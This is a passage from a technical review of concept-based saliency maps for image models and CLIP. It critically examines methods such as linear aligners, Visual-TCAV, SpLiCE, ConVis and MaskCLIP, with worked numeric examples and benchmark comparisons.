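Yamauchi and colleagues use a fifth of ImageNet's training images, about 256,000, and the objective involves no text. Text comes in only afterwards, when one compares the converted embedding with the CLIP embedding $t$ of a phrase:

$$t\cdot\big(Wf(x)+b\big) = (W^{\top}t)\cdot f(x) + t\cdot b$$

The vector $W^{\top}t$ is thus the concept direction in the backbone's space. Because $W$ is a least-squares solution, this direction also best predicts the product $t\cdot E(x)$ from the backbone's embedding. If the embeddings have length 1, this product is CLIP's image-text score for the phrase.

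The score behind a map made with this direction depends only on the backbone's features, but CLIP determines what the phrase means. Suppose a backbone has a feature for zebras but none for stripes, and most striped things in the training images are zebras. The direction for "stripes" will then point along the zebra feature. The map will highlight zebras but not a striped shirt, and a user who looks only at zebra photographs will conclude that the backbone encodes stripes.

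The aligner can also miss information that the backbone encodes. With a ResNet-50 and a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings, $W^{\top}t$ lies in the same subspace for every phrase, and that subspace has at most 512 of the backbone's 2,048 dimensions. At least 1,536 independent directions are perpendicular to it, so changes to the backbone's features along them don't affect the score for any text query.

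*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* reports that some aligned backbones classify images from class names more accurately than CLIP. This is one argument that the scores are more than a poor copy of CLIP's, since the backbones must have added information of their own. But a backbone can recognise whole classes and still have no direction for a finer concept such as "stripes".

A more direct test would be to measure the alignment error for a single phrase on images that the aligner wasn't trained on, and compare it with how much CLIP's score varies. If the scores for "stripes" have a standard deviation of 0.03, always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.0009. An aligner with an error of 0.0008 therefore accounts for only 11% of the variation, so a map for "stripes" would mean little. A low error would show that something in the backbone predicts CLIP's score,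 but it could still be the zebra feature. Checking this requires pictures of stripes without zebras.

Yamauchi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the word closest to an aligned embedding may correctly describe what the embedding encodes without explaining the classifier's label. In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "cat", but the aligned embedding best matches "cushions". Their method first isolates the features that contributed most to the label, then uses the aligner to put them into words, which gives "whisker spots" for the same photograph.

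Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, also consider alignment with a text encoder unfaithful to the classifier, and they connect phrases to the classifier without CLIP. An ImageNet classifier's head already pairs each of 1,000 class names with a weight vector. They embed each name with a text encoder never trained on images, then train a small network to predict the weight vector from the text embedding. For a new phrase, the network produces a weight vector that works like an extra class, so the direction is at least the kind that the head uses.

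A thousand examples are very few for learning a link between language and vision. To test it, Sammani and Deligiannis trained on 900 classes and predicted weights for the other 100. The table gives the percentage of images that three classifiers labelled correctly with the predicted weights:

| Backbone | Training classes, 1,000 options | New classes, 1,000 options | New classes, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
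| ResNet-50 | 66.8 | 33.3 | 50.9 |
| DINOv2-B | 79.3 | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 9.2 | 58.2 |

The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, does best when the new classes are the only options, but it gets fewer than one in ten right when the training classes are included too. Its predicted directions distinguish the new classes from each other, but an image of a new class usually matches some training class better than its own. The direction for an unfamiliar concept may therefore be largely a blend of directions for familiar ones.

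Errors like these make surprising results hard to interpret. Another classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a tench, a freshwater fish, but the best-matching description was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the classifier processes the fins in separate patches, which then look like legs. An error in the learned link would explain this match equally well.

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, work in the opposite direction, from features to words, and never compute a vector for the phrase. They train a translation network that turns a backbone's features into a prompt for a language model, which then writes a description. The language model and the backbone stay frozen, and the training data are three million images with captions. For a concept map, they feed in the features from one location at a time and record the probability that the language model gives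 to the query:

$$M(i,j) = p_{\text{LM}}\big(\text{query}\,\big|\,T(g_l(x)_{i,j})\big)$$

Here $g_l(x)_{i,j}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, and $T$ is the translation network. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Dani and colleagues show maps for "girl" and "smile", neither of which is an ImageNet class. They can also compare layers. At one spot in a picture, the last layer's features gave "pizza on a wooden table", while an earlier layer's gave "a plate of food at the table".

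The language model is the same at every location, so differences within a map come from the backbone's features. But the language model has also learned which words tend to occur together. If captions often mention pizza and tables together, features that indicate pizza could raise the probability of "table", and the map for "table" would be bright over the pizza.

The translation network is also applied to one location at a time, although it was trained with captions that describe whole images. During training, Dani and colleagues therefore average the features across positions, leaving out random positions and layers so that the network learns to handle partial input. When given only the last layer of a CLIP backbone, a version trained without these omissions scored 4.7 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, while the full method scored 75.9. An aligner fitted to whole images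 could fail in a similar way on single patches.

### Directions from example images

A concept direction can also come from images instead of text. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate their features at a chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. TCAV uses this vector to measure how sensitive a class score is to the concept, but doesn't produce a saliency map.

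De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, turn the CAV into a map. They compute it in a simpler way, by subtracting the average features of the random images from the average features of the concept images, because earlier work found that this gives more consistent vectors than a trained classifier. Averaging the result over all positions leaves one number $p_k$ for each feature map $A^k$, and the concept map is

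$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k\Big)$$

The formula is the same as Grad-CAM's, except that the weights come from example images instead of the gradient of a class score.

De Santis and colleagues also use the examples to set the scale. For each concept, they compute a typical high value on the maps of the concept images and another on the maps of the random images. They then rescale new maps so that the first value becomes 1 and the second becomes 0. If the two values are 10 and 2, a cell with a value of 6 gets 0.5 and anything below 2 gets 0. An image without the concept should therefore have a mostly dark map.

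A CAV's meaning depends entirely on the choice of pictures. It doesn't depend on CLIP, and neither the modality gap nor an ambiguous word affects it. In the toy embedding with coordinates for cat-likeness, size and stripes, suppose random images average (2, 2, 1). If the striped examples average (2, 2, 5), the difference is (0, 0, 4), which is purely stripes. If the examples are mostly zebras and average (2, 5, 5), the difference is (0, 3, 4), and the map for "stripes" will also respond to large animals. The aligner has the same zebra problem, but with a CAV the user can inspect the examples and replace them.

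Collecting the pictures takes work. De Santis and colleagues used 30 examples for each concept found through image search, a number they consider reasonable based on a stability test, and 500 random images for the ImageNet models. Moayeri and colleagues propose their text-based method as a way to avoid this work. One can also use both methods and compare the maps. If the directions from text and from pictures produce different maps for "stripes", at least one direction represents something other than stripes.

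### How much of an embedding words can reach

Giulivi and Boracchi claim that, with their method, words can reach everything in a CLIP embedding, which is true in a narrow mathematical sense. If the embedding has length 1, each image-text score gives a linear equation in its 512 coordinates, so the scores for 512 queries with linearly independent vectors are enough to solve for every coordinate. But scores for 512 random directions would work just as well, so recovering the coordinates this way doesn't show whether the words describe the embedding.

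Their vocabulary of physical objects also omits most of WordNet's 117,000 entries, including abstract concepts such as happiness, which they considered irrelevant to images. When Bhalla and colleagues described CLIP embeddings with words from captions, the results included terms that don't name physical objects, such as "macro shot" for one photograph and "blackandwhite bw" for another.

Bhalla and colleagues set a harder test, which is to rebuild each image embedding from just a few words. Their method, SpLiCE, centres the image embedding $z$ and the text embeddings of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. With the text embeddings as the columns of a matrix $C$, it then finds the weights $w$ that solve

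$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of words is from the embedding. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, pushes most weights to zero. The weights cannot be negative, since it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean. In most of the experiments, each image had 5 to 20 words.

The method assumes that the embedding of an image with two things in it is roughly the sum of their embeddings. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues pasted two pictures onto a blank canvas and approximated the embedding of the combined image with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were about equal, as expected, but the cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the true embedding was only about 0.76, leaving about 42% of the true embedding's squared length ($1-0.76^2$) unexplained. Some of this may be due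 to the blank canvas and the smaller size of the pictures.

How well words can represent an image embedding depends on the measure. When embeddings were rebuilt from 20 to 35 words per image, the accuracy of classification from class names stayed at 96% on one dataset and fell on three others, from 67% to 66%, from 90% to 86% and from 92% to 83%. This test favours words because it compares the rebuilt embedding only with other text embeddings, so it doesn't measure the loss of anything text can't express. Heads trained on CLIP's original image embeddings are a fairer test. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, such a head's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% when each embedding was rebuilt from about three words. However, the classes in all these tests have ordinary names, and a head for something hard to put into words might lose more accuracy.

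The words reconstructed the original embedding poorly as measured by cosine similarity, often no better than a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues plot these similarities for different numbers of words but don't give an overall figure for the share of the embedding that the words miss. SpLiCE also adds the average image embedding back in before the comparison, which raises the similarities. If two MSCOCO images have an average similarity of 0.3, the average embedding alone has a similarity of about √0.3, or 0.55, with a typical image, so a reconstruction that contained nothing about the particular photograph would already reach about 0.55.

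Bhalla and colleagues believe that the words miss mainly non-semantic "noise", such as lighting and camera angle, in which case concept maps lose little. But the dictionary also lacks some concepts that have names. On ImageNet, accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the dictionary, because one or two common words can't express "red-breasted merganser" or "American Staffordshire terrier". A list of short phrases also can't express relations, such as which of two animals is chasing the other. The experiments don't show how much of the remainder is noise and how much is content the dictionary lacks.

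A word with a positive weight may reflect an association rather than something in the picture. "Doll" was among the main words for ImageNet's kimono photographs, although they all showed real people.

Another approach is to learn the directions from the embeddings and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds each embedding from only a few of them. Yamauchi and colleagues generated images to activate the six features that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then checked whether the classifier still made the original prediction for these images. For a vision transformer, the top-1 accuracy was 0.11 with the embedding's own coordinates and 0.99 with the autoencoder's features. The coordinates of a transformer's embedding are evidently a poor guide to what it encodes. The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so Yamauchi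 and colleagues get names from CLIP through the same kind of linear aligner, and it is just as uncertain whether a word fits.

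## Concept Visualization: scoring image crops against WordNet definitions

The simplest way to turn a concept direction into a map is to cut the image into crops, embed each one separately, and compare it with the query. Concept Visualization (ConVis), which Giulivi and Boracchi published in May 2024, does this using only CLIP's two encoders, with no gradients or further training. Its distinguishing feature is its use of WordNet, both to score crops and to handle queries that name a broad category.

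WordNet, developed at Princeton University, links its entries through "is a" relations, such as "a car is a motor vehicle". Giulivi and Boracchi treat these links as a tree, in which a concept's descendants are all the entries below it, at any depth. "Banana", for example, is a descendant of "fruit".

### From crops to pixels

ConVis places a grid of points 16 pixels apart over the image. At each point, it crops two squares, with sides of 64 and 128 pixels, that both have their upper left corner at that point. CLIP embeds both crops, and ConVis averages the embeddings into one vector $e$. A 640 × 480 pixel image has 40 × 30 = 1,200 grid points, so CLIP embeds 2,400 crops.

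Next, ConVis computes the cosine similarity between $e$ and the embedding $d_t$ of the definition of every concept $t$ in its vocabulary $T$, which has about 7,000 concepts. The rank score of a concept $s$ is the share of concepts whose definitions are less similar to the crop than the definition of $s$:

$$\text{rank}(e,s)=\frac{\big|\{t\in T:\cos(e,d_t)<\cos(e,d_s)\}\big|}{|T|}$$

If 6,650 of the 7,000 concepts are less similar to the crop than "fruit" is, the rank score of "fruit" is 6,650/7,000 = 0.95.

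ConVis then does the same for every descendant of the query and keeps the highest value:

$$r(e,s)=\max_{u\in D(s)}\text{rank}(e,u)$$

Here $D(s)$ contains $s$ and all its descendants. If the crop shows a banana, the definition of "banana" might rank above those of 6,965 other concepts, which gives it a rank score of 0.995. The crop's final score for "fruit" is then 0.995 instead of 0.95.

Finally, each pixel gets the average score of the crops that contain it. A pixel away from the edges is in 8 × 8 = 64 of the large crops. If 16 of them show the banana and score 0.995 while the other 48 score 0.70, the pixel gets 0.77.

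Averaging the two embeddings lets the large crop resolve ambiguity in the small one. For example, a small crop showing only a dog's flank might have a similarity of 0.27 with "fur coat" and 0.22 with "dog". The large crop, which includes the head, might have a similarity of 0.20 with "fur coat" and 0.30 with "dog". If the two embeddings have the same length, ranking concepts by the averaged vector is the same as ranking them by the sum of the two similarities. The sum is 0.47 for "fur coat" and 0.52 for "dog", so "dog" ranks higher.

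The printed formula for the last step doesn't match its description. According to the caption of Giulivi and Boracchi's diagram, a pixel's value is the average over crops that contain the pixel. The formula includes every crop whose corner lies less than 128 pixels from the pixel, horizontally and vertically, in either direction. A crop extends only right and down from its corner, so it can't contain a pixel above or to the left of that corner. For a pixel on the grid, 15 × 15 = 225 crops satisfy the formula, but only 64 of them contain the pixel.

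The formula as written would make the map blurrier and shift its contents roughly 32 to 64 pixels up and to the left. That shift would probably have hurt ConVis in the localisation test described below, where it did fairly well, so I suspect the formula contains a mistake. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the formula against the released code.

A smaller distortion remains even if the caption is right. The two crops share a corner rather than a centre, so the small one covers only the upper left quarter of the large one. The small crop's content still counts towards every pixel of the large crop.

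### Ranks instead of similarities

Giulivi and Boracchi use the example of a plain blue patch of sky to explain why they chose ranks. The patch has so few visual features that its similarity to every concept may be low, including "sky". Its similarity to "sky" might be 0.18, while that of a detailed crop of a dog might be 0.19. On a map of raw similarities, the dog would then be slightly brighter than the sky. But if "sky" ranks above 6,990 concepts for the blue patch and only 4,000 for the dog, the rank scores are 0.999 and 0.57.

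Ranking thus has part of the effect of mean-centring, because it cancels any shift shared by all of a crop's similarities, such as the crop's average score over many texts. But a definition's average score over many images still affects its map. If CLIP scores a definition highly for almost any picture, that definition will rank high on almost every crop and its map will be bright all over.

Ranks also discard how closely each concept matches the crop. Leaving ties aside, the rank scores of the 7,000 concepts run from 0 to just under 1 and average 0.5 on every crop, whether it shows a crowded street or a bare wall. A high score means only that a concept matches the crop better than most of the others do, so a map can have bright areas for a concept that is absent from the image.

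Scores near the top also barely differ. The best-matching concept gets 0.9999 and the seventieth gets 0.99, though their CLIP similarity scores may be clearly different.

The values also depend on the vocabulary. On the crop where "fruit" ranked above 6,650 of 7,000 concepts, its rank score was 0.95. Adding 1,000 concepts that all match the crop worse would raise this only to 0.96. Without the maximum over descendants, adding 1,000 varieties of fruit that all match it better would lower the score to 6,650/8,000, or 0.83, although neither the image nor CLIP had changed. The maximum prevents this drop for "fruit" because the new varieties would count as its descendants, but "leaf" or "ball" would still lose rank on the same crop.

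### A head start for broad concepts

Taking the maximum makes sense because a broad definition can describe any one member poorly. A photograph of a zebra, for example, usually matches a definition of "zebra" better than a definition of "animal". But the maximum of many scores tends to be high even when all of them are noise.

Suppose a crop has nothing to do with the query, and the rank scores of the $n$ concepts in $D(s)$ are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that all of them stay below $x$ is $x^n$, so the maximum has an average of

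$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A concept without descendants has $n = 1$ and an average score of 0.5 on unrelated crops. The average rises to 0.9 with nine concepts and 0.99 with 99, so a relevant crop can hardly score higher than an unrelated one.

Real rank scores are correlated, so the effect is weaker than this. Definitions of dog breeds, for example, resemble each other and will rank high or low together on most crops. If all $n$ rank scores were equal, the maximum would average 0.5 however large $n$ was. The actual effect falls between these two cases and should be largest for categories whose members have little in common. A value of 0.95 may therefore be strong evidence on the map for "mountain zebra" but very weak evidence on the map for "animal".

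One could correct for this by computing each concept's typical score on crops from random images and comparing new scores with it, which ConVis does not do. De Santis and colleagues use random images in a similar way to calibrate their maps.

The maximum also affects the tiger example. Every descendant of "tiger" is also a descendant of "feline", so no crop, and therefore no pixel, can score lower for "feline" than for "tiger". If "tiger" has a rank score of 0.999 on a crop, the crop scores at least 0.999 for "feline", even if the definitions of "cat" and "feline" both have rank scores of 0.3. The map for "feline" will therefore be bright on both cats and tigers as long as CLIP recognises each animal separately. Giulivi and Boracchi take this brightness as a sign that CLIP places the two animals close together, but the map would look the same if CLIP embedded them far apart.

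The fact that tigers are felines comes from WordNet. A better test of what CLIP contributes would be to map "cat" on a photograph of a tiger, or to map "feline" using only that word's own definition.

### Testing the score on whole images

Giulivi and Boracchi tested ConVis in three ways. The first was the out-of-distribution test on six pairs of ImageNet categories, such as fruit and musical instruments. They compared ConVis's score with two standard detectors applied to CLIP's image embeddings. One was the maximum logit score, which is the highest class score a classifier gives an image. The other was an isolation forest, which flags embeddings that are easy to separate from the rest. Both detectors did worse when the two categories were close together in the WordNet tree. ConVis's score was best on five of the six pairs. The exception was garments against furniture, where its AUROC was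 0.862 and the maximum logit score's was 0.877. Giulivi and Boracchi attribute this to garment photographs that also show furnished rooms.

ConVis had an advantage in this comparison because its score used written descriptions of what to look for, while the two detectors had only images. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the descendants of "fruit" include the definitions of the fruits in the test images. The result is good evidence that CLIP can match dictionary definitions to photographs. The test used whole images and no maps, so it did not measure how well the method locates a concept within a photograph.

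### Finding birds

To test how well the maps locate objects, Giulivi and Boracchi used CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with a hand-drawn box around each bird. The test turns each map into a box by keeping only the pixels above a threshold and drawing the tightest box around the largest connected area. A box is correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn one is at least 0.5. The score, MaxBoxAcc, is the percentage of correct boxes at the threshold that gives the best result over the whole dataset.

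ConVis scored 76.2 without any training on CUB. CAM scored 73.2, and the best method, Hide-and-Seek, which removes random patches from the training images, scored 78.1. Giulivi and Boracchi took the figures for the other methods from *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a study that retrained CAM and five of its successors under equal conditions. They used each method's best result over several backbones.

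In the same study, a blurred spot placed at the centre of every image, whatever the image shows, scores 59.7, because photographers tend to centre the bird. A simple network trained on about five images per species with hand-drawn boxes averages 92.0. Later methods also score well above CAM. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) gives 90.2 for TS-CAM, a 2021 relative of CAM for vision transformers. *Discriminative Sampling of Proposals in Self-Supervised Transformers for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports 97.0 for its own method, DiPS.

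| Method | MaxBoxAcc on CUB |
|---|---|
| Spot in the centre of the image | 59.7 |
| CAM | 73.2 |
| ConVis, query "bird" | 76.2 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 78.1 |
| TS-CAM | 90.2 |
| Network trained on a few boxes | 92.0 |
| DiPS | 97.0 |

A higher score doesn't mean a method gives a better explanation. DiPS, for instance, trains a network to produce good maps rather than to show what an existing classifier depends on. Still, Giulivi and Boracchi's conclusion that ConVis matches other saliency methods holds only for methods published between 2016 and 2019.

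The queries also differed, with CAM and its successors producing a map for the correct species and ConVis producing one for "bird", since many of the species might be missing from WordNet. Giulivi and Boracchi consider this fair because every method is given the correct class and wrong classifications aren't penalised. I think it still favours ConVis. A classifier trained only on birds learns to tell species apart, which it can do from a beak or a wing bar, so its map may cover only that part. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* makes a similar conjecture about why CUB is hard for these methods. The word "bird" applies to the whole animal, so its map is more likely to fill the box.

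The test is also a weak measure of how a map responds to the query, because each image contains one prominent object and a method that highlighted that object regardless of the query would do well. Running ConVis on the same photographs with "furniture" as the query would have shown how much of the 76.2 is due to the word "bird".

Neither this test nor the whole-image test could have revealed that broad concepts start with higher scores. AUROC compares scores for the same concept across images, so a high starting level doesn't matter as long as relevant images score higher still. In the box test, the threshold can be set as high as the map requires.

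### Guessing captions from maps

In the last experiment, 18 master's and doctoral students with a background in AI tried to identify photographs they couldn't see. Each student worked on four photographs, drawn at random from ten MSCOCO photographs. For each one, the student could browse the maps for all 7,000 or so concepts, moving up and down the WordNet tree or searching by name, and then chose one of four captions. The wrong captions came from other MSCOCO photographs, so students couldn't rule them out by style.

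The students chose correctly in 55 of 72 cases, or 76.4%, against the 25% expected from guessing. Six students got all four right, eight got three, three got two, and one got one. Giulivi and Boracchi's significance test uses a sample size of 18, the number of students, although the 76.4% is a share of 72 choices. Those choices also aren't independent, since each student made four and all of them concerned the same ten photographs. Chance is still an implausible explanation, because guessing would yield only about 18 correct answers. But ten photographs are too few to know how well the result would hold for others.

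The students may not have needed the maps. If the wrong captions describe unrelated scenes, recognising one object is often enough to identify the right one. A student who sees that "zebra" scores high can pick the caption that mentions a zebra without noticing where the map is bright. A plain list of the highest-scoring concepts might have worked as well, but the study had no group that received one.

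Giulivi and Boracchi describe the task as a form of simulatability, the ability of people to predict a model's output from its explanation. But the correct answer here was a caption written by a person, not an output from CLIP. If CLIP mistook a kite for a bird, a map that showed this mistake would lead students to the wrong caption and score worse than a map that hid it. The study therefore measures how well the maps convey what is in a photograph, which reflects CLIP's interpretation only to the extent that CLIP interprets the photograph correctly.

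### Speed and known failures

A map for "dog" takes about 4 seconds and one for the broadest concept about 14. At 4 seconds each, 7,000 maps of one photograph would take almost eight hours. Giulivi and Boracchi cite computing time as the reason for preparing only ten photographs. Much of this computation seems avoidable, because the crop embeddings don't depend on the query and sorting a crop's 7,000 similarities once gives the rank score of every concept.

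The reported failures come mostly from the fixed crop size. In a photograph of an airport, ConVis does poorly on a small truck, probably because the truck fills so little of even the 64-pixel crop that other concepts outrank it. The aeroplane in the same picture is so large that a crop from the middle of its fuselage contains only a smooth pale surface, with no wing or tail to identify it. Low-contrast objects, such as a drink on a table next to a pizza, are also difficult.

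Because the crop size is in pixels, the result should also depend on the image's resolution. Doubling a photograph's width and height makes a 128-pixel crop cover a quarter as much of the scene. The truck may then become recognisable, while even more of the crops from the aeroplane may show only featureless surface.

Maps for "person" often highlight only parts of the body, because many crops of a person match clothing better than "person". Taking the maximum over descendants can't fix this, since WordNet's "is a" links connect a category with its kinds, not an object with its parts or clothing. Maps for "car" may have the same problem, with "wheel" outranking "car" on some crops.

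ConVis's reliance on WordNet also limits the claim that it works for any concept. "Rusty car" has no WordNet entry, and Giulivi and Boracchi had to use "bird" because they couldn't count on finding the CUB species there. One could embed a free phrase and rank it against the 7,000 definitions, but the phrase would have no descendants in WordNet.

### Earlier maps for arbitrary text

Giulivi and Boracchi claim that ConVis is the first method to provide saliency maps for any semantic concept. In their conclusion, they claim more narrowly that it is the first to explain CLIP's embedding space for any concept.

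The broader claim conflicts with work from eight years earlier. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, produced heatmaps for arbitrary sentences. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and kept it fixed. It turns an image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors, which a second network reads one after another before it writes a caption. To find the regions that matter for a word $w$, they keep the feature vector of one region $i$, discard the other 63, and record the probability $q_i(w)$ that the second network gives to the word, given the words before it in the query. The loss for the region is

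$$\text{Loss}(i,w)=\log\frac{1}{q_i(w)}$$

A region where "bicycle" has a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.6, and one where it has a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. To make the map, the losses are reversed in sign and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the first region is brighter. For a phrase, the losses of its words are added before rescaling. Dani and colleagues later used a similar idea for their maps, with a large language model in place of the caption writer.

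The maps were not very accurate. On a set of photographs with a hand-drawn box for each phrase, the brightest point fell inside the box for 50.1% of phrases, hardly more than the 49.2% for always choosing the centre of the photograph. The maps did better than the centre for animals (69.0% against 59.9%) but worse for people (60.1% against 64.7%). Rescaling also gave words such as "a" and "is" a bright spot.

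Ramanishka and colleagues explained a captioning model, which outputs words, so one can object that the words are in a sense its classes. The objection is stronger against *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which describes making maps for phrases by averaging the maps of single words. Those words came from a classifier trained on about 18,000 image tags, so each was an actual class.

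It is weaker against *Learning to discover and localize visual objects with open vocabulary* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which placed image regions and words in one space. Ye and colleagues trained the system on captioned images so that an image would match its own caption better than another caption. Their map for a word is the cosine similarity between the word and each region, multiplied by a measure of the region's general importance. This is close to the concept maps that CLIP makes possible, but it works only for words in the training captions, and Ye and colleagues wanted to train an object detector, not to explain a backbone.

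The narrower claim, about CLIP, conflicts with more recent work, including Lin and colleagues' CLIP maps and *gScoreCAM* (2022), which describes a gradient-guided method for finding objects from an open vocabulary with CLIP. The closest precedent is a tutorial on CLIP saliency maps that was already in the 2022.3 documentation of OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks. The tutorial takes random crops of an image, computes the cosine similarity of each crop with a text query, and uses that similarity to update the map.

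The remaining contributions, ranking a query against a large vocabulary and taking the maximum over the query's descendants, depend on WordNet. I know of no earlier saliency method that does either, but both refine an existing idea.

### Separate crops and the embedding of the whole image

ConVis embeds only crops of the image, while an end-task model built on CLIP normally receives one embedding of the whole image. Giulivi and Boracchi say the map shows which regions relate to a concept in the CLIP embedding of the image, but their formulas don't include the whole-image embedding.

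The difference matters because CLIP's image encoder combines regions in more complicated ways than averaging the embeddings of crops, as Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with two pictures on one canvas suggests. If it did average them, the product of the image embedding with a text embedding would be the average of the crops' products, and a map of those products would divide up the image's score as CAM divides up a class score. ConVis's map still wouldn't, because its ranks and maxima don't preserve the sum.

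A crop map can therefore highlight a concept that is nearly absent from the image embedding, or miss one that is present in it. In a wide landscape with a small dog in one corner, a crop around the dog shows little else, so "dog" will rank near the top for that crop, but the embedding of the full picture may barely reflect the dog. Conversely, CLIP may recognise a birthday party from the combination of a cake, balloons and a group of people, although no 128-pixel crop contains more than one of them. The map for "party" could then be dim everywhere even though the image-text score for "party" is high.

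Crops also look unlike most captioned photographs once they are resized for CLIP. The smaller CLIP models take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, so a 64-pixel crop has to be enlarged 3.5 times and becomes a blurry close-up. In the full image, the encoder processes the same pixels at a different scale and with their surroundings. Ramanishka and colleagues also scored one region at a time, but their feature vectors came from a pass over the whole image and so retained some context.

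Methods such as RISE measure how hiding parts of an image changes its score, whereas ConVis scores crops of the image directly. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, hiding one may barely lower the image's score for "dog", because the other remains, so each dog looks unimportant. ConVis scores both highly, since each is recognisable by itself. ConVis is therefore more useful for finding everything in a picture that CLIP would call a dog, while hiding regions is more relevant to explaining why the whole picture has a high score for "dog".

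Giulivi and Boracchi's experiments don't bridge this gap because none of them used both maps and embeddings of whole images. The out-of-distribution test used only the embeddings, and the bird and student tests used only the maps. A direct check would be to cover the part of an image where its ConVis map is brightest, embed the full image again, and see whether the image-text score falls further than when a random region of the same size is covered. Until someone runs such a check, a ConVis map is best read as a record of what CLIP recognises in each image crop on its own.

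## Maps from patch tokens and attention heads

ConVis embeds thousands of crops but never the whole photograph. A vision transformer computes a vector for every patch in a single pass over the whole image, and a map can use those vectors instead. Some of these maps measure how closely each patch resembles the query, while others measure how much each patch adds to the image-text score. These measures can differ widely for the same patch.

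### Comparing patch tokens with the query

The simplest approach takes each patch token from the last layer, applies the projection that CLIP normally applies to the class token, and computes the cosine similarity with the text embedding. This works badly in plain CLIP. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted its average outside the object from its average inside. This difference, called the score contrast, would be about 0 for a map unrelated to the object. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the patch maps scored between −17% and −23% on four datasets, so the maps were on average brighter on the background than on the object.

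The main reason is that CLIP's loss depends only on the class token's final vector. No later step uses the patch tokens from the last layer, so training never optimized them to match text. For the same reason, a bright background on this map is no evidence that CLIP's score depends on the background.

In *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) trace the failure to the last layer's attention. In an attention layer, every token has a query vector (unrelated to the text query), a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each token's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. In CLIP's last layer, only the class token's query affected the loss, so training did not directly optimize the weights computed from the patch tokens' queries.

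Suppose an image has a dog patch with the value vector (1, 0) and a grass patch with (0, 1), and the text "dog" has the embedding (1, 0). If each patch draws 80% of its output from the other and 20% from itself, the dog patch ends up at (0.2, 0.8) and the grass patch at (0.8, 0.2). Their cosine similarities with "dog" are then 0.24 and 0.97, so the map is bright on the grass.

### Patch tokens that store global information

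A few patch tokens also stop representing their own part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, mostly in uniform background areas. A linear classifier predicted an ordinary token's position correctly 41.7% of the time, but a long token's only 22.8%. Identifying the type of aircraft in a picture from one token was 79.1% accurate with long tokens and 17.1% with ordinary ones. The network seems to reuse patches with little content to store information about the whole image, so a patch of empty sky may closely match "aeroplane".

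CLIP models have such tokens too. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced them in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer. By changing where these neurons were active, the researchers could move the long vectors to any position. In one test, misleading words written on photographs of objects fooled CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the long vectors onto the words cut this to 7.5%, which suggests that those patches lost their own content.

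Jiang and colleagues also moved the long vectors to an extra token outside the image. For maps of the class token's attention, the average IoU with objects then rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

But long tokens are probably not the main reason plain patch maps fail. When Jiang and colleagues trained a linear layer to segment images from OpenCLIP's patch tokens, the average IoU was 40.2% before the change and 40.3% after. Darcet and colleagues trained OpenCLIP from scratch with extra tokens and got a similarly small improvement, from 26.6% to 26.7%. Long tokens do more damage to maps that use the class token's attention, because the class token gives them large weights.

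The number of long tokens in a model also depends on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues counted DINOv2 tokens longer than 150, and Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% in each model, so every model has some by that definition.

### MaskCLIP

Zhou, Loy and Dai's repair, MaskCLIP, discards the last layer's query and key vectors and uses the value vectors directly. Let $a_i$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $i$, $v_i$ the patch's value vector, and $F$ the linear step that follows. Because $F$ is linear, the class token's output splits up by patch:

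$$F\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i F(v_i)$$

Training did shape the vectors $F(v_i)$, since the image embedding depends on their weighted sum. MaskCLIP compares each of these vectors with the text embedding. In the two-patch example, the dog patch gets a similarity of 1 and the grass patch gets 0.

On PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with outlines for 59 classes, this raised the average IoU from 9.0% to 21.7% without any training. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) points out that the maps are still noisy. One reason may be that the earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, which changing the last layer can't undo. Zhou, Loy and Dai reduced the noise by averaging the predictions of patches with similar key vectors. This raised the average IoU to 23.9%, but in one photograph it spread the label "horse" over the entire image.

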